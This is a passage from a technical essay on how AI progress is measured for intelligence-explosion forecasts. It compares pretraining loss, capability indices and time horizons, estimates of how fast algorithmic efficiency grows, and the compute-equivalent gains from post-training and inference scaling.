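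The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. It implies that scores at constant loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with an interval of 35 to 75. About half the measured progress would therefore have happened even if nobody had lowered the loss of a base model, and Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

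In this equation, the release date represents everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months. The obvious candidates are better post-training and longer reasoning at inference. Developers may also have trained more directly for the kinds of questions in benchmarks, which would raise scores more than it raised general ability. Ivanov does not know how far the estimate applies to the leading closed models, or under a cap, where companies would put more of their effort into post-training. Using only one laboratory's models can change the estimate considerably, though it stays within the margins of error.

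Given Kaplan's and Ivanov's results, a forecaster can either keep the loss-based definition of S and model the other half of progress separately, or define performance more broadly so that post-training counts as an improvement in S. Combining a loss-based history of S with a broad estimate of S's effect on research would attribute the gains from post-training to pretraining.

### Whose text and whose tokens

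Models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose one company's model splits a document into 1,300 tokens and another's splits it into 1,800. If the first model's average loss is 0.90 per token and the second's is 0.65, each has a total loss of 1,170 on the document. The models predict the document equally well, but the second looks much better when loss is measured per token.

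Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, raised this problem on the day of Pachocki's proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard, and the arithmetic is simple, since the total loss can be divided by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. The published figures still have the problem, which may also affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves because each company also uses its own test data.

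After correcting for tokens, researchers must still choose which text to use. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's evidence suggests that the effect is small. Across the 19 models, losses on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material rose and fell together, and the choice among them hardly changed the result, although losses on individual datasets agreed less well.

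Even on a perfectly chosen text, loss counts every token equally, so it weights each ability by how often it helps predict the next token. If one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, such as the last line of a proof, and a new model raises its probability of getting these tokens right from 10 to 90 per cent, its average loss falls by only 0.0022. That is about a hundredth of the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a slight improvement in predicting punctuation could have the same effect. Few people would choose these weights to measure skill at research.

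### The capability index

A benchmark tests an ability directly, but only over a limited range. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2 in 2025. Around 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93 per cent by answering correctly. A forecaster who used MMLU alone would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

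A *capability index* links many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as easier ones run out. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the main public example. As the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it uses item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare people who have answered different questions. In the usual form, each model has a capability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a steepness *k*. The predicted score is

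score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−k(θ − d)</sup>)

A computer searches for the values of θ, *d* and *k* that together best reproduce all the known scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27 per cent, one at 140 should score 50, and one at 150 should score 73. Between capabilities of 170 and 180, the predicted score rises only from 95 to 98 per cent, so distinguishing models in that range requires harder benchmarks. Not every model has to take every test if enough models have taken overlapping sets.

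The formula gives each model a single θ, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at writing may get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. Adding more mathematics benchmarks would tend to move the first model ahead. A good fit shows that abilities have mostly risen together in the models that companies have built, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing so when AI systems direct their own development. Unlike the weighting of tokens in loss, the assumption that abilities rise together can be checked, because one θ per model would predict individual benchmark scores badly if they stopped doing so.

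The index's zero point and the size of its points are conventions. Predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every θ and *d*, or if we double every θ and *d* and halve every *k*. A model that scores 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one that scores 80. Equal differences are meaningful, because ten more points always multiply the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 in the example above, but this depends on the curve in the formula. A different S-shaped curve would space the models differently.

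Scores also depend on who computes them and how. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to the companion notes *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the two sets of tests overlap so little. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic ran its own recent models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public settings. A reasoning model can score higher with more inference compute, so each score applies to a model using a particular amount of inference compute.

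OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 when measured by Epoch's index, but in 2026 when measured by loss. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that the best scores on the index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and traces the change to OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar break only in late 2025. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in 2024. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, with no comparable break in the index.

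### The time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised a measure whose units mean something outside the statistical fit. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Testers first record or estimate how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks. They then run the AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, a typical curve is

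probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

With *k* = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the system should succeed at 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon depends on the success rate testers require. At 80 per cent, the same system has a horizon of 30 minutes.

This is the same formula that the capability index uses, with the logarithm of *h* as the system's capability and the logarithm of *t* as the task's difficulty. The index estimates the difficulties as part of the fit, while the time horizon bases them on how long the tasks take people. A score in hours therefore has an interpretation that a score of 149 points lacks. But the time horizon assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for machines, and that going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from one month to two.

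The post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that the tasks differ in more than length. The short ones tend to be easy and need no special knowledge, like a web search, while the long ones tend to be machine-learning projects that need expertise and hard problem-solving. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better coding or more knowledge rather than a greater ability to sustain work. This matters for extrapolation because a system that has learned machine learning may still be unable to stay on task for a month.

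The choice of test tasks also matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from index scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons are extrapolations, so part of the gap may come from converting index scores into hours. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings. With a gap that large, a system that can handle a working week of benchmark tasks could handle little more than an hour of real work. Timing people also becomes expensive as tasks grow longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

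### Two readings of Anthropic's fourfold threshold

The choice of measure once affected when models needed safety testing. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy called for new tests when a model had four times the *effective compute* of the last model tested. Readers interpreted the term in two ways. In the narrow sense, effective compute is the compute that older methods would have needed to reach the new model's pretraining loss. In the broad sense, it is the amount of compute equivalent to all improvements in capability, including those from post-training.

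The two measures can differ widely. In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their index scores differ by 10.5 points. Effective compute in the narrow sense therefore did not grow between them, and the threshold would not have triggered new tests. But if Anthropic's index responds to software efficiency at the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimate for Epoch's, 10.5 points corresponds to about a fivefold difference in effective compute, which exceeds the threshold.

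Both senses fit the equation E = C × S, with the same physical compute (C) but different software efficiency (S). Anyone comparing growth rates of "effective compute" from two sources therefore has to check which kind of performance each source held fixed.

### What each measure takes for granted

Of the four requirements for an explosion, the three measures handle ranking, units and self-application differently:

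| Measure | Basis for the ranking | Basis for the units | Link to AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The test text weighs abilities suitably, and post-training is equal | The fitted curve, including L<sub>∞</sub> | None in the measure itself |
| Capability index | One dimension describes all the benchmarks | The assumed shape of the score curve | Only through benchmarks that test research skills |
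| Time horizon | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI | Each doubling of task length is an equal step | Only if the timed tasks resemble research |

Loss, a capability index and a time horizon each reduce an AI system to one number, so anyone who uses them assumes that systems can be ranked. This assumption is hardest to notice with loss, because an average over tokens can always be computed, however unevenly a model's abilities develop, and converting it into effective compute makes it look like a physical quantity. With a capability index or a time horizon, testers can at least look for systems that do much better on some tasks than the single number predicts.

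The main advantage of these measures over "intelligence" is that they have units. A forecaster can state what a doubling means on each scale and what would have to be true for doublings to be equal. But each measure is at most correlated with a system's ability to improve AI. A lower loss on OpenAI's code does not by itself make a system better at lowering loss, and a system that finishes eight-hour programming tasks may still choose poor experiments. Takeoff models represent the link between performance and AI improvement separately, through the exponent ε, and no performance score shows whether the return is sufficient.

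## Measuring software efficiency at fixed performance

Researchers infer software efficiency (S) by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance, because they cannot observe it directly. Most published estimates of its growth lie between 1.1-fold and tenfold a year. This range is wide enough that the choice of estimate can determine whether a takeoff model predicts an explosion.

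When S and research effort both grow steadily, the returns to software research, *r*, equal the growth rate of S divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers at leading laboratories that research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year. Growth rates are the logarithms of these yearly factors, so *r* is about 0.1 if S grows 1.1-fold a year, 1.3 if it triples and 2.7 if it grows tenfold. If research effort rises in proportion to software (ε = 1), an explosion requires *r* above one. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the runs in the slowest fifth for software growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

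### Fitting a trend to past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for more than 400 language models on standard test texts, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as developers add parameters (N) or training data (D), and let both become more effective over time:

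L = L<sub>∞</sub> + a/(N·e<sup>nt</sup>)<sup>p</sup> + b/(D·e<sup>dt</sup>)<sup>q</sup>

*t* is the number of years since the base year, and *n* and *d* are the yearly rates at which better software increases effective parameters and effective data. Training takes about 6ND operations, so effective compute is 6ND times S, where S is e<sup>(n+d)t</sup>.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), so S grew about 2.7-fold a year. Later researchers put the total efficiency gain implied by this work at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Growth in physical compute still contributed more than algorithms to the improvement in performance over the period.

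The equation assumes steady exponential growth. It also makes S depend only on the date, which implies that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. If laboratories with better software also tend to use more compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review by Anson Ho, the first author of the earlier study, describes a critique of this kind by the economist Parker Whitfill. Whitfill argued that true growth might be as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls this potentially devastating.

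Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which better software changes the exponents *p* and *q*, so that its benefit depends on the size of the training run. These fitted almost as well as their preferred version, so the data on past models provide little evidence about whether a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### Following one level of performance

A simpler procedure, which needs no scaling law, is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how quickly the required compute fell. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, applies this procedure to an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A weighted average over many scores gives 60-fold growth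 in software efficiency a year, and the median is 16-fold.

Each line rests on few models, so one unusual model can greatly affect it. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 244-million-fold in a year. More plausibly, Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its ability, so its efficiency was easy to beat.

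Efficiency can also be tracked through the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that this price fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of the fall. To account for them, the study restricts the data to open models, whose prices depend less on one company's profit margin, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to algorithms. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli uses 3.2-fold as the study's figure, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

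This closely matches the trend in pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and notes that all three imply halving times of six to eight months. But the price study measures the cost of running a model, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train one. Developers can make a model cheaper to run at the same score by training a smaller one for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A falling price can therefore partly reflect the use of more training compute.

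### Splitting growth into compute and software

A forecaster can also start with the growth of a broad performance measure and subtract what compute explains. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute alone, and that 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens it by γ per cent:

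growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of S)

Comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families gave an estimate for γ of about 0.45. Models in one family share the same software, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. With this estimate, the equation gives threefold yearly growth in S if the horizon doubles every seven months and training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The result is sensitive to γ. A value of 0.40 would give 4.3-fold growth, and 0.50 would give 2.4-fold.

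Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 37. Their estimate has the advantage of including post-training, but it relies on two families of open models, which may be a poor guide to how the leading closed models respond to compute. Epoch AI estimates about sixfold a year from a similar split of its capability index, with intervals from 2 to 50 across different model families.

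### Retraining old designs

All these methods depend on historical records in which software, data and compute changed together. An experimenter can separate them by training old and new designs on the same data. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did it for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), to see which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain.

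They began with *ablations*, experiments that replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They swapped older components, one at a time, into a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Changing where the network rescales its internal values saved the most compute, a factor of 1.9, and a newer method of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.4. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

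The gains also overlapped. Moving from an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer arrived in 2017, to a modern Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine may run worse there than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, and the tester would then overestimate how much engines had improved.

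The researchers added estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested, including better data, which brought the total efficiency gain at small scale to about 76-fold. The earlier estimate was about 290 times larger.

### Larger gains at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and compared how their reducible loss, the loss above an estimated floor (L<sub>∞</sub>) of 1.9, fell with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

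The reason is that the two curves have different exponents. Suppose the reducible loss ℓ is *a*C<sup>−α</sup> for an old design and *b*C<sup>−α′</sup> for a new one. Reaching a given ℓ takes (*a*/ℓ)<sup>1/α</sup> operations with the old design and (*b*/ℓ)<sup>1/α′</sup> with the new one. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the efficiency of the new design relative to the old:

S = K × ℓ<sup>−(1/α − 1/α′)</sup>

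K is a constant. If the exponents are equal, ℓ drops out and the efficiency ratio is the same at every level of loss. If they differ, the ratio depends on the loss, so the new design's efficiency advantage is defined only at a specified level.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows 18-fold with each halving. By contrast, an early Transformer and a modern one had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the improvements between them save a similar proportion of compute at any size.

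Developers also gained efficiency by changing how they divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, a DeepMind team used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and training data should grow together. This correction saves more compute at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, though the strongest models that year used more. At that scale, switching from LSTM to Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, correcting the balance of data and model size by 3.7, and everything else they included by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 per cent of this gain in logarithmic terms. The total is still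 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data might explain part of the difference.

The extrapolation extends several orders of magnitude in compute beyond the experiments. With the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> operations held fixed, narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent changes the total to 485, and widening it by 25 per cent changes the total to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but have put little effort into large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still provide most of the gain in each of these cases.

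Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute the fall to algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed, modest level of performance, well after the Transformer arrived, which suggests that progress at small scale may not be slow. Faster chips also shorten training, so the figure is strong evidence only if the hardware stayed the same.

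### Why the rates differ

The table gives central estimates of yearly growth in S from these methods.

| Procedure | Performance held fixed | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, gains independent of scale | Loss on text | 1.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Retraining image classifiers | Accuracy of a 2012 program | 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown |
| Retraining, extrapolated along the compute trend of notable models | Loss on text | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
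| Time trend across past models | Loss on text | 2.7-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| Inference prices of open models | Science questions | 3.2-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
| Splitting growth in the time horizon | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Splitting growth in a capability index | Epoch's index | 6-fold | Epoch AI |
| Overall judgement, including post-training | Capability in general | 10-fold | Epoch AI |
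| Least compute to reach each score | Artificial Analysis's index | 16-fold | MIRI |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of performance measure. Eli's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports rates of roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold on perplexity and on general knowledge and science tests, but more than tenfold on mathematics and coding, where developers have focused their post-training.

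Another part comes from uncounted compute, which looks like better software because S is a residual. In *distillation*, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 per cent of its training compute. A forecaster who counts only the small model's training sees a gain of about thirtyfold, although the small model could not have existed without the larger one. Companies also publish little about the compute they use for post-training, so estimates that include the benefits of post-training often leave out much of that compute.

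Epoch AI describes its estimate of tenfold yearly growth in software efficiency as a guess, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so growth at that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Their designs do not look different enough for that, though better data and gains that appear only at large scale could each account for much of such a gain. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, which implies a lower growth rate of two- to fivefold a year.

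Tadepalli combines four of these rates, giving the price estimate half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the pretraining trend, the scale-independent gains and a separate estimate for image classifiers. The average gives an *r* of 1.07. The four rates measure different quantities, so averaging them doesn't reduce error the way averaging noisy measurements of one quantity would. *r* would be 1.36 using the price estimate alone and 0.1 using the scale-independent gains alone.

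### Progress relative to what?

If the size of a gain depends on scale, a forecaster also has to choose a design to compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They all use *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their software efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer, in which every token passes through the whole network.

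Nobody invents anything during this series, so the later models look more efficient than the earlier ones only because an LSTM would fall further behind at their scale. Measured against an LSTM, progress could continue to look exponential for as long as training runs kept growing.

This problem is more serious than the changes of scale that leave a growth equation's conclusion intact. Squaring S doubles its growth rate, but no positive power of S can turn zero growth into exponential growth. The choice of base-year software in the definition of S sets the units and can also determine whether S grows at all.

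### Effective compute with hardware held fixed

The equation E = C × S suggests that a developer can raise C and S separately. With the fitted exponents for the Transformer and the LSTM, however, S rises in proportion to C<sup>0.39</sup>. Ten times as much physical compute raises S about 2.4-fold without any change to the software, and effective compute rises about 24-fold. More generally, if I stands for gains that are the same at every scale,

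S = I × C<sup>κ</sup>

and

growth of S = growth of I + κ × growth of C

E = C × S still holds for any one model. But part of the historical growth in S came from larger training runs, and that source of growth disappears when C stops growing.

A software intelligence explosion is by definition a takeoff with hardware held fixed, so the distinction could change a forecast. Suppose S grew 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and 1.63-fold of this came from using a better-scaling design on ever larger runs. New inventions would then account for only 1.65-fold. With research effort growing 2.4-fold a year, *r* would fall from 1.15 to 0.58, below the threshold of one. These figures come from different studies and only illustrate the size of the effect, but a model that credits all growth in S to research effort overstates *r* in this way.

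The error can also occur in the next step, when forecasters convert software growth into capability growth. Cunningham and colleagues took an estimate from Epoch AI's research of how strongly capability responds to training compute and used it for software too. They point out that this works only if compute and software affect capability solely through their product. A forecaster mixes two references by measuring software growth against an LSTM but taking the response to compute from tests of Transformers.

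C can still rise somewhat when hardware is fixed, because C is the compute used in one training run and a company can give that run a larger share of its chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Putting all of the research compute into one run would raise C tenfold, but the company could gain this increase only once and would have no compute left for experiments.

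Large experiments matter because small tests may miss inventions whose benefits appear at scale. An invention could even make small models worse and large ones better. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would hinder the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use. Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume in their forecasts that experiment compute is the only input to software progress, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of S. They state that this assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so their forecasts cannot count as evidence against one.

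### Which efficiency matters

The leading laboratories already train at very large scale, so the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in tiny models may matter little for them. This is a good reason to use the large-scale rate in a forecast where compute keeps growing. It is a weaker reason when hardware is fixed, because a laboratory that uses Transformers at full scale already has the gain.

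A *new* design with a steeper curve, by contrast, would provide its whole advantage at the laboratory's present scale at once, without more chips, and the advantage would be greater at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, an invention like the Transformer increased efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and several hundredfold at 2023 levels. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* holds that such algorithms can support an argument for or against a software intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

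The outcome then depends on how often researchers, human or automated, can find such designs. Epoch AI suspects that they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them, so it considers an explosion somewhat less likely. But it also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. If better data can keep improving capabilities at fixed compute, scale dependence is a weaker obstacle to an explosion.

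Very high rates such as MIRI's measure *catch-up* efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to match what another model has already done. A follower can distil the leader's outputs, copy published methods and train for benchmarks that the leader was not aiming at. None of this helps a laboratory trying to build the most capable model yet. Epoch AI explains that if the largest training run so far used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, distillation can reproduce its abilities with less compute, but it does not let a developer use another 10<sup>25</sup> operations to go beyond them.

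Catch-up efficiency still matters in a takeoff model because a laboratory with one AI system that can do research could distil it into a version that needs less compute to run. It could then run many more copies on the same chips, which would add research effort even if no copy were more capable than the original. A model should use the rate for *running* a system at fixed performance to project the number of copies, and the rate for *training* at the frontier to project the ability of the next system. Takeoff models with only one S use the same rate for both.

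## Converting post-training gains into compute

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. A takeoff model that expresses all progress as effective compute has to convert such gains into compute. Forecasters do this with the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match an improvement's benefit.

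Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on a mathematics test, and 55 per cent with a calculator. If the same kind of model would need five times the training compute to score 55 per cent without one, the calculator has a gain of 5. The forecaster can then multiply software efficiency (S) by 5 and leave the rest of the takeoff model unchanged.

### The 2023 study

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, applied this method to a range of post-training techniques. Let p(C) be the score that a family of models reaches with training compute C, and let p* be the score of one of these models after the improvement. C′ is the amount of compute at which the unimproved family would reach p*:

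p(C′) = p*, and gain = C′/C

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched published results for cases in which a small improved model beat a larger plain one, which shows that the gain is at least the ratio of the two models' training compute. They sorted the techniques into five categories, with one example of each here:

| Category | Example | Gain | Inference compute per answer |
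|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, which asks the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
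| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |
| Data | Minerva, fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, more than 67 on mathematics | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The extra training usually used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute.

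The gain does not include the compute used to run the model. In the example with 100 candidate answers, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. But the small model used 200 times its usual compute per question, which is about seven times what the large model needs if compute is proportional to model size.

The estimates also depend on which family of models is used as the baseline. The figure for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. Extra compute therefore improved performance less than it should have, which made chain of thought look more valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests.

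### One technique, several gains

Retrieval lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts text. In the experiments that Davidson and colleagues used, every model trained on 420 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters. On Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval predicted better than a plain model with 7.5 billion. The ratio of their sizes gives a compute gain of at least 43. On ordinary web text, a model with retrieval needed 425 million parameters to beat the same plain model, for a gain of 17. On two other tests, retrieval made almost no difference, so the gain was about 1.

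The conversion gives the values 43, 17, 1 and 1. Their mean is 15.5 and their median is 9. Their geometric mean, which suits quantities that multiply, is 5.2, but it would fall to 3.0 if the researchers had included two more tests on which retrieval had no effect. A forecaster who multiplies S by any of these averages is implicitly choosing how much weight to give each kind of text.

Newer work shows the same pattern. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) reports a gain of 3.6 from retrieval for the open model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, and at least 11 when retrieval is combined with other run-time methods. Retrieval helps more in science and mathematics, while sorting the retrieved passages by relevance adds more in the humanities and social sciences.

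Very large gains often come from tests on which extra training compute raises scores only slightly. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds *b* points to a score, a technique that adds Δ points has a gain of 10<sup>Δ/b</sup>. LATS beat a simpler agent by 39 points on a question-answering test. Davidson and colleagues estimated *b* as 15 from only two models, which gives a gain of about 400. The gain would be about 20 if *b* were 30 and about 7,900 if *b* were 10. Their formula also gives Minerva's fine-tuning a gain of 1,700 on competition mathematics, or 1.2 million when the model takes a majority vote among its answers. On a general science test, the corresponding gains are 5 and 12. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these numbers implausibly high.

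### Reasoning training and longer thinking

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* extended the method to the change from GPT-4o to o1. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute and found the compute at which it reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the multiplier ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to training compute. About a tenth of a wider set of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. For instance, reasoning barely helped models guess where a photograph was taken.

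Part of this gain comes from training and part from the longer thinking that reasoning models do. Epoch compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking both on and off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* attributes most of the initial gain to longer thinking, which used about 30 times as many tokens in one example.

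Ord also estimated how much reinforcement learning would match a given increase in inference compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Reinforcement learning therefore needs twice as many factors of ten for the same improvement. Earlier research suggested that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the pretraining compute. Together, these figures give a rough exchange rate:

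100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning

The early gains from reinforcement learning required little extra compute because companies started by doing so little of it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

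Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking accounts for much of the benefit, but doubts Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes rest on few points. In another study, scores rose with compute more than twice as fast under one reinforcement learning method as under another. The exchange rate between the two kinds of compute is therefore likely to change as methods improve, so a forecast of software progress that treats it as constant is uncertain.

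### Trading training for inference

According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times the inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared groups of models on GPQA Diamond. To score 70 per cent, one group needed about 111,000 inference tokens, while a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude), although these token counts imply 14 times. Smaller models also use less compute per token, so the increase in inference compute was probably less than 14-fold.

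The trade works only within limits. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that it holds over a few orders of magnitude, after which returns diminish. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period. The rate also varies with the task. Of two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on a scientific programming test, but the smaller gained more on a test of tool use.

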